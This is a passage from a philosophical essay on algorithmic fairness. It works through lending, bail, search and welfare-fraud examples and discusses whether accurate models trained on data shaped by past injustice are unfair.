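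A court that knew this and kept the old tool would impose a disadvantage on Group 1 that its purpose didn't require. Under N, the old tool would then be unfair, even though it satisfies predictive parity and applies one rule to everyone. The new tool's ten-point gap, by contrast, comes entirely from the difference in base rates. If nobody can reduce it further without making the tool much worse at its job, it isn't harmful bias on this definition, whatever made the base rates differ.

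## Is a model unfair when its data accurately record an unjust world?

Suppose that for decades, employers in a city kept members of group B out of well-paid jobs. Families in B saved less than families in group A and left less to their children. The discrimination has since stopped, and 1,000 people from each group now apply to a lender whose model uses only savings to predict repayment. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings and 60% of those without would repay, and the model has learned these rates exactly. Like the bank in earlier examples, the lender earns $300 on a good loan, loses $700 on a default, and approves applicants who score above 0.7.

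| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with savings (score 0.9) | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants without savings (score 0.6) | 200 | 600 |
| Applicants who would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Applicants who get a loan | 800 | 400 |
| Borrowers who repay | 720 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| People refused who would have repaid | 120 | 360 |

The records contain no mistakes. The label is repayment itself, savings predict it equally well in both groups, and telling the model who belongs to B wouldn't change any score. Yet applicants from B are half as likely to get a loan because of how employers treated their parents. Critics of P can't attribute this disadvantage to an error like the one that kept Ines from getting her loan, and supporters of N can't promise that cleaner data would remove it.

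### Two assumptions about what data show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate three things that a lender can easily confuse. The "construct space" contains the qualities it would like to judge, such as an applicant's ability to repay. The "observed space" contains what it can measure, such as savings, and the "decision space" contains its loans and refusals. They call a rule fair if people who are close in the construct space get decisions that are also close:

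d(x, y) ≤ ε implies D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here d(x, y) is how much applicants x and y differ in the qualities that matter, D is how much the decisions about them differ, and ε and ε′ are small numbers. The lender sees people's savings but not their ability to repay, so it can't check its model against this definition without assuming something about how the two are related.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that differences between people in the data closely match the real differences. This was false for Ines, because the bank's records made her look riskier than she was. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter. If so, any large gap between them in the data must come from distortion.

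Two lenders with identical records and identical models, which approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B, could disagree about whether the model is fair. If one lender assumes that its records reflect applicants' real ability to repay, it will call the model fair because people with the same ability get the same decision. It will think equal approval rates unfair because it could reach them only by treating people of equal ability differently. If the other lender assumes that the groups are equal, it will conclude that the model discriminates and will want to bring the rates together.

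*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that many disputes over whether to compare individuals or groups are really about these assumptions. More data of the same kind may not settle these disputes because, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out, people usually cannot measure the quality they really care about.

In this example, though, we know that the lender's data are accurate and that the groups differ in their ability to repay, since 84% of A would repay and only 72% of B. That seems to vindicate the lender.

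### Equal potential, unequal savings

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that "we're all equal" can mean either that the groups have the same abilities now or that their members were born with the same potential. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever makes people with equal potential end up with different abilities, and "measurement bias" for data that misdescribe those abilities. Group B has suffered from life's bias but not from measurement bias. Two people can therefore agree that the groups have equal potential and that the lender's data are accurate, but disagree about whether the lender is fair.

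*On the Apparent Conflict* gives an example in which records show that women repay loans less often than men. If lenders have been more patient with men who pay late, the records exaggerate the difference. If more women than men are raising children alone and so find it harder to repay, the records are accurate. Either way, the women aren't responsible for the circumstances that lower their scores, which is a reason to treat the two cases alike.

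This argument suggests that a system should select equal shares of two groups if and only if the groups have equal potential and the difference between them in the data comes from either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias. People disagree about which influences are unjust. On some views, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Discrimination by employers is much more clearly unjust, so under this rule the lender should equalize its approval rates.

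But Hertweck and colleagues go on to reject the rule. In their counterexample, discrimination has left one group living beside polluting factories, so more of its children develop a severe disorder before birth. A perfectly accurate test predicts which children will develop it, and a treatment during pregnancy cures them but gives them recurrent migraines. Doctors who rely on the test treat more children from that group. To equalize treatment rates between the groups, they would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child migraines. No patient has reason to want that, so an unjust cause doesn't always make unequal results unfair.

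The lender can use only part of this defence. Some of the people it refuses would have defaulted and may be better off without the loan. But its predictions are far from perfect, and it refuses 360 people in B who wanted the money and would have repaid it.

### Measures that preserve bias and measures that transform it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness measures by whether they take existing inequalities as a baseline. As Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, bias-preserving measures, such as predictive parity and equal error rates, compare a model's predictions with real outcomes to check whether the model adds any bias of its own. Bias-transforming measures, such as equal approval rates, are meant to reduce existing inequality.

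A lender with perfect foresight would lend to 840 people in A and 720 in B. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy the bias-preserving measures, but its approval rates would still differ. The actual lender satisfies predictive parity, because 90% of its borrowers in each group repay, but it refuses half of the people in B who would repay and only 14% of those in A. Even a measure that accepts the existing difference in repayment between the groups can therefore give the lender a reason to re-examine its model.

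Urchs and colleagues also describe a bias-transforming method for loans. If a society decides that women aren't responsible for the gender pay gap, a lender could correct incomes for that gap before scoring applicants. Our lender could likewise credit members of B with the savings they would have had in a fair city. But people repay loans with the money they have, so the corrected scores would mispredict who will repay.

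Urchs and colleagues chose a bias-preserving approach for their study of search engines and publication databases. They reasoned that correcting the data requires describing an ideal world, and that people with different values will describe different ones. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the bias-preserving choice neutral. A lender that takes present savings as its baseline has also judged which inequalities it may act on.

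### Does the lender make an old wrong worse?

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that a lender in this position has a moral reason to act differently, however accurate its data. In her view, people compound an injustice when they take it, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting and thereby add to the harm. For example, a woman whose partner abuses her is more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge her more for life insurance. The insurer didn't abuse her, but its decision makes the abuse cost her money too. Similarly, discrimination has left people in B without savings, and when the lender refuses them for lacking savings, it may stop them from buying a home.

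Using different features might not help. Hellman imagines a man called Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender looks at credit history, health and marital status instead of salary. But low pay and the stress of discrimination can affect all three, so the same injustice may still lead the lender to refuse him. In the 2023 version of *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman stresses that better data can't fix this kind of unfairness.

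Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, and that other reasons can outweigh it. She accepts that it may make a difference only at the margins. Our lender would expect to lose $10 on an applicant who scored 0.69 but $300 on one who scored 0.4, so Hellman's reason might justify the first loan but not the second. A company that is alone in accepting such losses may also lose business to its rivals, so she suggests that protecting abuse victims may require a law that binds every insurer. Many US states have passed such a law.

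Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that decisions like this involve the lender in the original wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because of a violent tendency that began with childhood abuse. Eidelson thinks the state isn't using the abuse against the prisoner, because the test would be just as informative in a world without child abuse. Likewise, savings would predict repayment even in a just city. The case would be different if the lender treated membership of B as a sign of low savings, since that shortcut works only because of the discrimination.

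Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ on this point. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), Lippert-Rasmussen is also sceptical of a duty not to compound injustice, but contrasts it with a largely overlapping duty not to worsen the position of people who are already unjustly badly off. That duty seems easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the lender's reasons, so the lender can't escape it by pointing out that it cares only about savings.

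### Inequality that follows a visible line

Eidelson's own objection is that a lender making two-thirds of its loans to A helps to maintain "patterned inequality", his term for inequality that follows a visible trait such as race. Such inequality does damage that the same amount of inequality, scattered at random, would not. People start to use the trait to guess who is unskilled or unreliable, and members of the poorer group, expecting rejection, have less reason to invest in skills. Their friends and relatives tend to be poor as well, so fewer people can help them get a job or a loan. If the group also carries a stigma, the public may see its poverty as normal and feel little urge to address it.

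Imperfect prediction makes the pattern worse. Members of B are 46% of the applicants who would repay but only 33% of the borrowers. As Eidelson explains, disadvantaged people who will do well tend to look less promising in advance, because they have more in common with people who do badly. He told the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness that this sort of concern grows as an algorithm becomes more accurate. That is true if we compare the lender with a lottery, which would give both groups the same chance of a loan. But perfect foresight would shrink the gap in approval rates from 40 percentage points to 12, so a more accurate model can also be better for B.

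Eidelson objects to the society that the lender's decisions help to sustain. He doesn't think the lender necessarily treats any applicant unfairly, and his objection would be just as strong if the pattern of inequality had come about innocently. A defender of P could therefore accept everything he says about patterned inequality and still call the lender fair.

### Who gets the worse predictions?

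Lazar and Stone's theory of "situated predictive justice" does support a charge of unfairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think background injustice can give us reasons to care about a difference in a model's performance, even if those reasons wouldn't apply in every possible world. In Hedden's example, the coins in one room were harder to predict by chance, and nobody had a complaint. The lender decides correctly for 80% of applicants in A but only 60% in B, because discrimination left more of B without savings and the lender can't easily tell which people without savings will repay.

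According to Lazar and Stone, the model is unfair if the lender could do better for B without making A unreasonably worse off. Suppose the lender can also get rent records. In each group, half of the applicants without savings have paid their rent on time for years. Of these, 80% would repay a loan, compared with 40% of the other half. A model that also uses rent records approves 900 people in A and 700 in B, and it is right about 86% of A and 78% of B. The lender earns $40,000 more, and everyone the old model would have approved still gets a loan.

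The old scores were accurate, since 60% of people without savings do repay. But they didn't distinguish reliable tenants from everyone else, and people in B were three times as likely as people in A to lose a loan as a result. A lender that could easily get the rent records and didn't would have a weak justification to offer those tenants. Using the records doesn't remove the effects of past injustice, however. Hellman notes that discrimination can make it harder to pay rent regularly, and the approval rates are still 20 points apart.

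### The case for leaving the model alone

Adding rent records gives the lender's defenders a much stronger case. The lender now refuses 300 people in B and 100 in A, each of whom has only a 40% chance of repaying. Employers, not the lender, wronged the people in B. Raising their scores to 0.75 would not make them more likely to repay, and the lender would no longer know how much money it was risking.

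Equal approval rates could also hurt the people they are meant to help. To approve 90% of B, the lender would have to make 200 more loans, and 80 of these borrowers would repay while 120 would default. The lender's profit would fall from $280,000 to $220,000, but some of the 120 might lose their homes. Eidelson gives a similar example about mortgages and accepts that if looser lending left enough people bankrupt, the concern about patterned inequality would be a reason to keep the stricter criteria.

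Replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't solve the problem, because they too would have to judge applicants by their past. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that racial inequality in risk assessment comes from the nature of prediction itself. She thinks removing inputs correlated with race, adjusting algorithms to equalize their predictions, and giving up algorithms are superficial remedies at best.

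If the lender does want to help B, it can keep the scores and change how it uses them. Eidelson cites a 2018 paper in which Jon Kleinberg and others argue that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the best available predictions and set different thresholds. The lender could then see how much each concession costs, such as $10 at a score of 0.69.

Taxpayers could also bear the $60,000 loss. If the government paid $500 of the lender's loss on each default, the lender would break even on the 200 extra loans. But this wouldn't protect the borrowers who default or help people too poor to apply. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Eidelson cites, observes that cash reparations to every member of a disadvantaged group, or larger payments to its poorest members, would serve compensatory justice better than affirmative action does. Cash would also reach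 people in B who never apply for a loan.

These are good arguments against falsifying the scores. They are less convincing as a reason for the lender to do nothing, because the government may never pay.

### Why imagining a just city gives little guidance

Fazelpour and Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most technical work on fairness follows what political philosophers call ideal theory. Researchers describe a fair state of affairs, measure how far a model departs from it, and adjust the model to close the gap. In the lender's case, this would mean describing a just city and telling the lender to lend as it would there.

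For our lender, this produces contradictory advice. In a just city, A and B would probably get loans at similar rates, so the lender should equalize its approval rates. Lenders in a just city would also ignore people's groups, so this lender should too. But if it ignores groups and judges people by savings and rent, its approval rates will differ. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems about error rates in the same way. The lender controls only its own predictions, so it can't create every feature of a just world by itself.

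Requiring a model to accept groups at equal rates without using group membership can make things worse. Fazelpour and Lipton describe research on graduate admissions in computer science, in which a model had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex. The model favoured applicants in subfields that attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine learning, where women were scarcer. Our lender might similarly give extra points to everyone in a district where most people belong to B, which would help residents from A but not members of B who lived elsewhere.

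Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting from the actual injustice and asking what causes it, who has a responsibility to correct it, and what a proposed remedy would do over time. The answers may differ for two lenders with identical models. If one of them refused loans to all members of B for thirty years, it owes them repair for its own conduct and can't leave that to taxpayers, while a lender that opened last year owes them less.

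### Is the model harmfully biased?

The middle definition allows only the disadvantages that a system's legitimate purpose requires. By that definition, the model that used only savings was harmfully biased if the lender could easily have got the rent records, even though every score was true. N then implies that the model was unfair.

The model with rent records is not harmfully biased if the lender has no better information and no cheaper way to narrow the gap. The model is meant to help the lender lend profitably to people who will repay, and equal approval rates would cut the lender's profit by a fifth and leave 120 more people in default. N doesn't imply that the model is unfair or that it is fair, and Hellman's reason for helping applicants near the threshold still applies.

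A supporter of N could instead count every harmful disadvantage that results from past injustice as harmful bias. The improved model would then be biased, and N would imply that it was unfair until the approval rates matched or the city had changed. The lender could avoid unfairness only by refusing people who would repay or by making loans that will probably fail, though some people will still welcome the verdict because it keeps attention on the injustice. The definition would also imply that a refusal is biased when the applicant is poor because of discrimination, but not when an applicant with the same record is poor because of an illness. The middle definition is better here because it counts disadvantages as bias when the lender can reasonably do something about them.

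It can also give different verdicts on the same model depending on who uses it. Suppose the city opens a public bank to help families whom the old employers kept poor, and the bank buys the lender's improved model. The bank doesn't need to make a profit, and it could offer smaller loans that more people could repay. Suppose it still refuses three in ten applicants from B because the model gives them low scores. The bank's purpose doesn't require those refusals, so the model is harmfully biased there, and N implies that it is unfair there.

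## Can a system be fair with some harmful bias left, or unfair with none?

The public bank's model has harmful bias, but it isn't a counterexample to N, because the families it refuses can reasonably complain that it is unfair. Critics who think every system is biased could reject N on the broader ground that, if they are right, N implies that no system is fair.

### Can a search engine be neutral?

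Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, gives an argument of this kind about search engines, that none can rank pages by relevance and nothing else. Campaigners for "search neutrality" understand a neutral search engine as one that ranks this way. The founders of Foundem, a price-comparison site, started the campaign after Google changed its search algorithm in June 2006 and their site fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s, though it still ranked highly on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

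Relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a child who has just heard of hurricanes searches for the word. One page explains in detail how hurricanes form but discusses only an obscure storm. Another explains less but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people discuss much more often. Say the first page scores 9 for informativeness and 3 for popularity, and the second scores 4 and 8. If the search engine gives informativeness a weight of w and popularity a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 3 + 6w and 8 − 4w, so the first page wins only if w is above 0.5. An engineer can't work out from the idea of relevance alone whether w should be 0.4 or 0.6, and has to consider something else, such as computing costs or what would be good for children to read.

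The child is only curious and has no purpose precise enough to fix the weights w. A more precise purpose might fix them, because it affects which pages are useful. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all. A page that answered the priest's question might be useless to another robber, who would want to know why Sutton chose banks.

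Choosing the weights at random doesn't help either. Phillips-Brown imagines a news outlet that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws a name from all six, each candidate has an equal chance, but a Republican is twice as likely as a Democrat to be interviewed. If it draws a party first and then a name, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. So the outlet can't be neutral both between candidates and between parties.

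Phillips-Brown leaves room for complaints about biased search engines by distinguishing two kinds of bias. A search engine has "failing-on-its-own-terms bias" if its rankings systematically depart from its aim, as Google's apparently did when they pushed rival shopping services to the fourth page and below. It has "other-values bias" if anything besides its aim influences the rankings. Every search engine has some other-values bias, because something has to settle the order of pages when relevance doesn't. But no search engine has to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one, so failing-on-its-own-terms bias is avoidable.

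Neither kind of bias is harmful by definition. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it, and Google defended the result by saying that its algorithm ranked pages by relevance. If a search engine with that aim systematically ranked such pages low, it would fail at its aim, but most of its users would be better off.

Other-values bias can do harm. Suppose Black-run businesses tend to be less popular online than white-run ones, and a search company gives popularity a high weight to save money on computing. Black-run businesses then lose customers. If a lower weight would give equally relevant results at little extra cost, the search engine has harmful bias under the middle definition. But the company can avoid this bias because relevance doesn't determine how much weight popularity gets. Phillips-Brown's argument shows that some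 value besides relevance has to influence the ranking, but it doesn't show that this value has to be harmful.

The same is true of a court tool that combines the risk of a new crime with the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. Somebody has to decide how much each risk counts, and any choice will leave some defendants worse off than another choice would have. If no available choice does less harm overall, the remaining disadvantage isn't harmful bias under the middle definition. This assumes that people can compare one group's losses with another's, which may be difficult. But the critic has to show that every possible system is *harmfully* biased, and neither this argument nor the theorems about conflicting error rates show that.

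### Does fairness require bias?

In *Defining bias in AI-systems*, Lindloff and Siegert (2025) go further and argue that a fair model has to be biased. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum using data on every child in the world, so there is no sampling bias. The model sets the same expected progress for a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa, a selectively mute girl in urban Europe and everyone else. They think this is unfair because the children have different needs. They say a fair model would have "good" bias, which responds to differences that matter, but not "bad" bias, which is unequal treatment based on irrelevant characteristics, such as race in hiring.

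This is consistent with N, because good bias isn't harmful bias. Suppose a teacher with 20 pupils gives each an hour of individual help a week, then decides to give the girl two hours so that she can answer in writing. The other 19 lose about three minutes each. The school's purpose requires this small disadvantage, because the school is supposed to teach everybody and she can't learn as much in one hour as they can.

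The uniform curriculum, however, does have harmful bias, because it holds back some children whom a more flexible one would teach better. N therefore implies the verdict that Lindloff and Siegert want. Their example is instead a problem for P, since the model applies one standard to every child.

Their way of telling good bias from bad is also incomplete, because a relevant difference isn't enough to justify unequal treatment. Reading speed affects exam results, so a school that expelled slow readers to raise its average would be acting on a relevant difference. The teacher's extra hour is acceptable because it serves a legitimate purpose and disadvantages the other children very little.

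### Less biased than a judge

A system can have harmful bias and still be a great improvement. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, which Narayanan quotes, Jon Kleinberg and others used simulations to compare judges with a machine learning model. They estimated that relying on the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without any more crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

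Suppose the judges wrongly jail 30% of harmless defendants in one group and 10% in another, while a model would wrongly jail 10% and 5%. The court should probably switch to the model, since both groups would be better off and the gap would narrow. But harmless defendants in the first group would still be twice as likely to be jailed as those in the second, and they could reasonably ask why the court hadn't bought another model if one at the same price could avoid this. Being fairer than the judges doesn't make the model fair, so someone who thinks fairness requires the absence of harmful bias can recommend the switch and still call the model unfair.

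Simulations also leave out how judges respond to a model. According to research that Narayanan quotes, white defendants in Kentucky benefited more than Black defendants when courts introduced risk assessment. The tool wasn't more racially biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less. An invented example with two counties shows how this can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike:

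| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 |
| Urban county | 500 | 500 |
| Released before the tool (50% in both counties) | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Released after the tool (80% rural, 50% urban) | 970 of 1,400 (69%) | 330 of 600 (55%) |

If defendants in the two counties are equally risky, the urban judges could release more people without endangering anyone. The court system as a whole therefore has harmful bias, although an audit of the tool wouldn't find any.

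Comparing a model with judges also assumes that courts should detain people at roughly the current rate. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Survey answers about imagined crimes and jail terms are a weak basis for policy. But if the conclusion is right, a model could outperform judges on every measure and still recommend detaining people who should not be in jail.

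### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The state could close the two counties' new racial gap by ordering the rural judges to release only 50% of defendants again. That would put 300 more people in jail, 270 white and 30 Black, without freeing anyone.

This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even though it wouldn't help the blind. Many people find that absurd. A critic of N can similarly argue that if fairness requires the absence of harmful bias, it can require changes that hurt some people and help nobody.

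But N implies only that the court system is unfair as it stands, not that the state should jail the 300. A much better way to make the system fairer is to persuade the urban judges to release more people. If those judges had a good reason for their caution, such as defendants in the city being more dangerous, the gap wouldn't be harmful bias on the middle definition and wouldn't make the system unfair under N. And if the state had to choose between keeping the gap and jailing the 300, it could keep the gap and admit that the system was unfair, since fairness isn't the only thing that matters.

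The objection does more damage to the converse of N, the claim that a system without harmful bias is always fair. After the order, both counties would release half of their defendants, and no group would be worse off than another. But the 300 would be in jail for no good reason. They could complain that the state owes harmless people their freedom, whatever it does to others. So removing harmful bias this way would still leave the system unfair.

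### How much bias is too much?

A very small bias makes a better counterexample to N. Suppose the bank has corrected its model for farmers. About 20 of its 100,000 applicants each year are professional harpists. Their scores are 0.01 too low because of a quirk in how orchestras pay them, an error that an engineer could fix in an afternoon. Perhaps one harpist in 50 has a true chance of repaying just above 0.7 and is refused a loan because of the error, which works out to one wrong refusal every two or three years.

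The error is systematic, it harms people, and the bank's purpose doesn't require it, so the model has harmful bias. N implies that the model isn't fair, yet someone could sensibly call it fair.

The obvious explanation is that fairness comes in degrees. A kitchen can be clean with a crumb on the floor, though it isn't *perfectly* clean. N can similarly mean two things:

- **Strict reading:** a system is perfectly fair only if it has no harmful bias.
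- **Everyday reading:** a system is fair enough to deserve the word only if it has no harmful bias.

The harpist example refutes the everyday reading but not the strict one. A supporter of N can also claim that harmful bias always makes a system less fair than it would be if someone removed the bias without making anyone worse off. This claim gives the bank a reason to fix the error even if its model is already fair enough. It gives no reason to jail the 300, since that would make them worse off.

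Anyone who accepts that a system can be "fair enough" with some harmful bias left has to decide how much is acceptable. The number of people affected, the harm to each of them and the cost of a remedy all seem relevant. But a harpist whom the bank refuses loses just as much as Ines did, even if few others have the same problem.

People also disagree about who should decide what counts as fair. Narayanan gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 used data on costs and efficiency to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust, but that scholars can't settle how large a gap is acceptable or how much of the country's past injustice Amazon has to remedy. In his view, those questions should be settled through democratic politics, and a definition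 of fairness that the public rejects will meet fierce resistance however well philosophers defend it. This is a good point about who has the authority to impose a standard, but the public's standard could still be wrong, since majorities have often tolerated serious unfairness.

### "Managed" bias

NIST's phrase "fair with harmful bias managed" doesn't require bias to be absent. NIST says that trustworthiness "ranges across a spectrum" and that organizations usually have to make trade-offs between its characteristics. It adds that measurements can reveal a trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake.

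Asking companies to manage harmful bias is reasonable because they can show that they have done it. A bank with records of only 20 farmers can't prove that its model treats farmers well, but it can show an inspector that it looked for errors, corrected those it found and kept checking. However, a bank can do all this and still have a biased model, or do none of it and have an unbiased one by luck. NIST's wording is about what an organization does, so it doesn't refute N, which is about what a fair system is like.

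The wording may also change. The phrase appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That list doesn't mention bias or fairness, although the framework's passage on fairness does refer to "equality and equity". On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comments.

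According to the 2023 framework, systems in which harmful biases are mitigated "are not necessarily fair". For example, people with disabilities or without good internet access may be unable to use a system even if its predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups.

This example shows that balanced predictions aren't enough for fairness, but it is less clear that it shows the same about the absence of harmful bias. If a blind customer can't complete the bank's online form, the bank's system puts blind people at a disadvantage that its purpose doesn't require. The system is then harmfully biased, even though the model isn't. To show that a system without harmful bias can be unfair, a critic needs an example of unfairness that doesn't consist of treating some people worse than others.

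### Unfair to everyone alike

Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to find fraud among 100,000 claimants. Because of a fault in how it matches records, the program wrongly flags 1,000 of them at random. Everyone runs the same 1% risk, whatever their race, income or address. The agency stops their payments immediately, doesn't say what they are supposed to have done and doesn't let them appeal. No group is at a disadvantage, so there is no harmful bias, but the agency is still unfair to the people it accuses.

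Narayanan says agencies have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, relying on flawed data and giving them no chance to appeal. A scandal over one such system in the Netherlands led the prime minister and cabinet to resign in 2021. The Dutch tax authority also used people's nationality to judge their risk, so this isn't a pure case of unfairness without bias. But even if the authority had ignored nationality, a parent who had to repay thousands of euros because of a mistake would still have needed a way to correct it.

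An appeal isn't much use to people who don't know the case against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several explanations an institution might offer, including information about the training data, an audit of the system's accuracy, and an account of what counted most in a person's case. An audit might reassure the public, but a claimant whose file contains someone else's salary needs to see the salary. That might be enough for her to spot the mistake, even if nobody can fully explain the model.

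Narayanan finds that it has been much harder to get companies and governments to add such protections than to fix statistical disparities. One reason is cost, since institutions often automate decisions to save on staff, and hearing appeals takes staff. Vendors sometimes promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring that a human always make the final decision.

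Hiring tools raise a similar problem. Journalists tested one that scores video interviews and found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video greatly raised its score. Such a tool is biased against people without bookshelves, but Narayanan asks us to suppose that a tool's scores are effectively random and show no gap by race, sex or any similar trait. He thinks the tool would still demean applicants by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine. He adds that employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Comparing applicants for a single job would not reveal that inequality.

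A lottery can be a fair way to choose between equally good applicants, so not everyone will agree that a random screen is unfair. But unlike the screen, a lottery isn't presented as a measure of merit, and applicants don't have to prepare for it. The screen is more unfair if some applicants are better qualified than others and the employer has no serious way to identify them.

In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Aaron Schultz (2026) suggests that algorithms may be unable to treat people fairly even if their data are unbiased and their outcomes are fair. He draws on Rawls's idea that members of a fair society regard one another as free people, who can form and revise their own idea of a good life and whose claims deserve a hearing. Schultz argues that an algorithm can't regard people in any way because it doesn't think. He also says that if a court denies bail because a tool gives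 a defendant a 75% chance of fleeing, the court treats the defendant as something to predict.

If this were right, almost no predictive system could be fair, with or without bias. But a judge who denies bail because a defendant has missed three hearings is also making a prediction, and few people think this alone fails to treat the defendant as free. A tool's lack of a mind doesn't settle the matter either, because the duty to respect the defendant belongs to the court, which consists of people. Schultz accepts that a decision may still be fair if the person making it has reasons besides the algorithm's output. That suggests the narrower conclusion that courts must give defendants reasons and listen to their replies.

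### The same mistake at every lender

An applicant can also suffer from how lenders' decisions combine. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse a random 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given reliable borrower is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, 10% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan from any of them, although no lender makes more mistakes than before.

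Creel and Hellman were concerned about this kind of exclusion in Jamila's case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it can happen even if the lenders buy different products, as long as the developers trained them all on data with the same anomaly. On this account, the unfairness comes from the exclusion rather than the inaccuracy.

Someone who thinks that the absence of harmful bias guarantees fairness could reply that the shared model is biased against the 1,000 people it always gets wrong. This reply is reasonable if the model penalizes a name such as Jamila, because the model then puts people with that name at a systematic disadvantage. But if the 1,000 have nothing in common except the model's mistakes, the reply implies that every imperfect model is biased.

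It is also hard to say which system is unfair. Each lender could point out that its own mistakes would do little damage if the others used different models. The complaint seems to be about the market. A regulator could require lenders to use different models or to have a person review applicants whom several other lenders have refused. No lender could discover the problem by testing only its own model.

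### Is the algorithm the wrong thing to criticize?

Narayanan thinks the debate about fair algorithms often rests on a category error. People who ask whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about its statistical properties, which he thinks reveal little about what happens to people. Or they may be asking about the whole decision-making process, which they can't judge by studying the algorithm alone.

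Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, to show what the usual approach leaves out. We could still ask whether a state should jail people for crimes they haven't committed yet. Some critics say the practice fails to respect people as responsible agents. Others object that defendants can't understand or challenge their scores, or that jailing many people from one community harms everyone who lives there. Narayanan doesn't try to settle the debate about detention, but removing every disparity from the tool wouldn't settle it.

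He also worries that attention to bias can protect bad practices. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product can identify good workers. If the software is already a way to avoid fixing a broken hiring process, he says, making it fair is "a bandage for a bandage". He admits that it is hard to test whether such small improvements delay deeper reform.

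His argument is a strong reason not to infer that a decision is fair just because an algorithm is unbiased. But "category error" is too strong a term for the mistake. A mechanic can sensibly call a car's brakes unsafe, meaning that they make the car unsafe to drive. In the same way, we can call a model unfair because of what it does to people when an institution uses it. For example, researchers found by studying the health software's scores that it disadvantaged Black patients.

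N and P can both be defended against this criticism if "system" means the whole arrangement that produces a decision, including the model, the staff and any chance to appeal. If the bank's engineers corrected Ines's score but the bank still refused to explain its decisions or hear appeals, its applicants would have a complaint that no further work on the model could resolve.

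## Does discrimination law treat uniform application as enough?

Discrimination law doesn't settle what is fair. It covers only certain traits in certain areas of life, and legislators also have to consider what people can prove and what lawsuits cost. Ines would have no discrimination claim in the United States as a farmer, because occupation isn't a protected attribute, but that doesn't weaken her complaint that the bank was unfair. Still, judges have had to decide, in cases involving real employers and tests, whether a company does enough by applying one rule to everyone.

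American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The lender that refused everyone in group B did this, even though it applied its rule consistently. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification. If the law banned only disparate treatment, a company could usually defend itself by showing that it chose a neutral rule for honest reasons and applied it to everyone.

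### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers in certain jobs to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. But they were the same for everyone, and the lower courts found that the company hadn't meant to discriminate.

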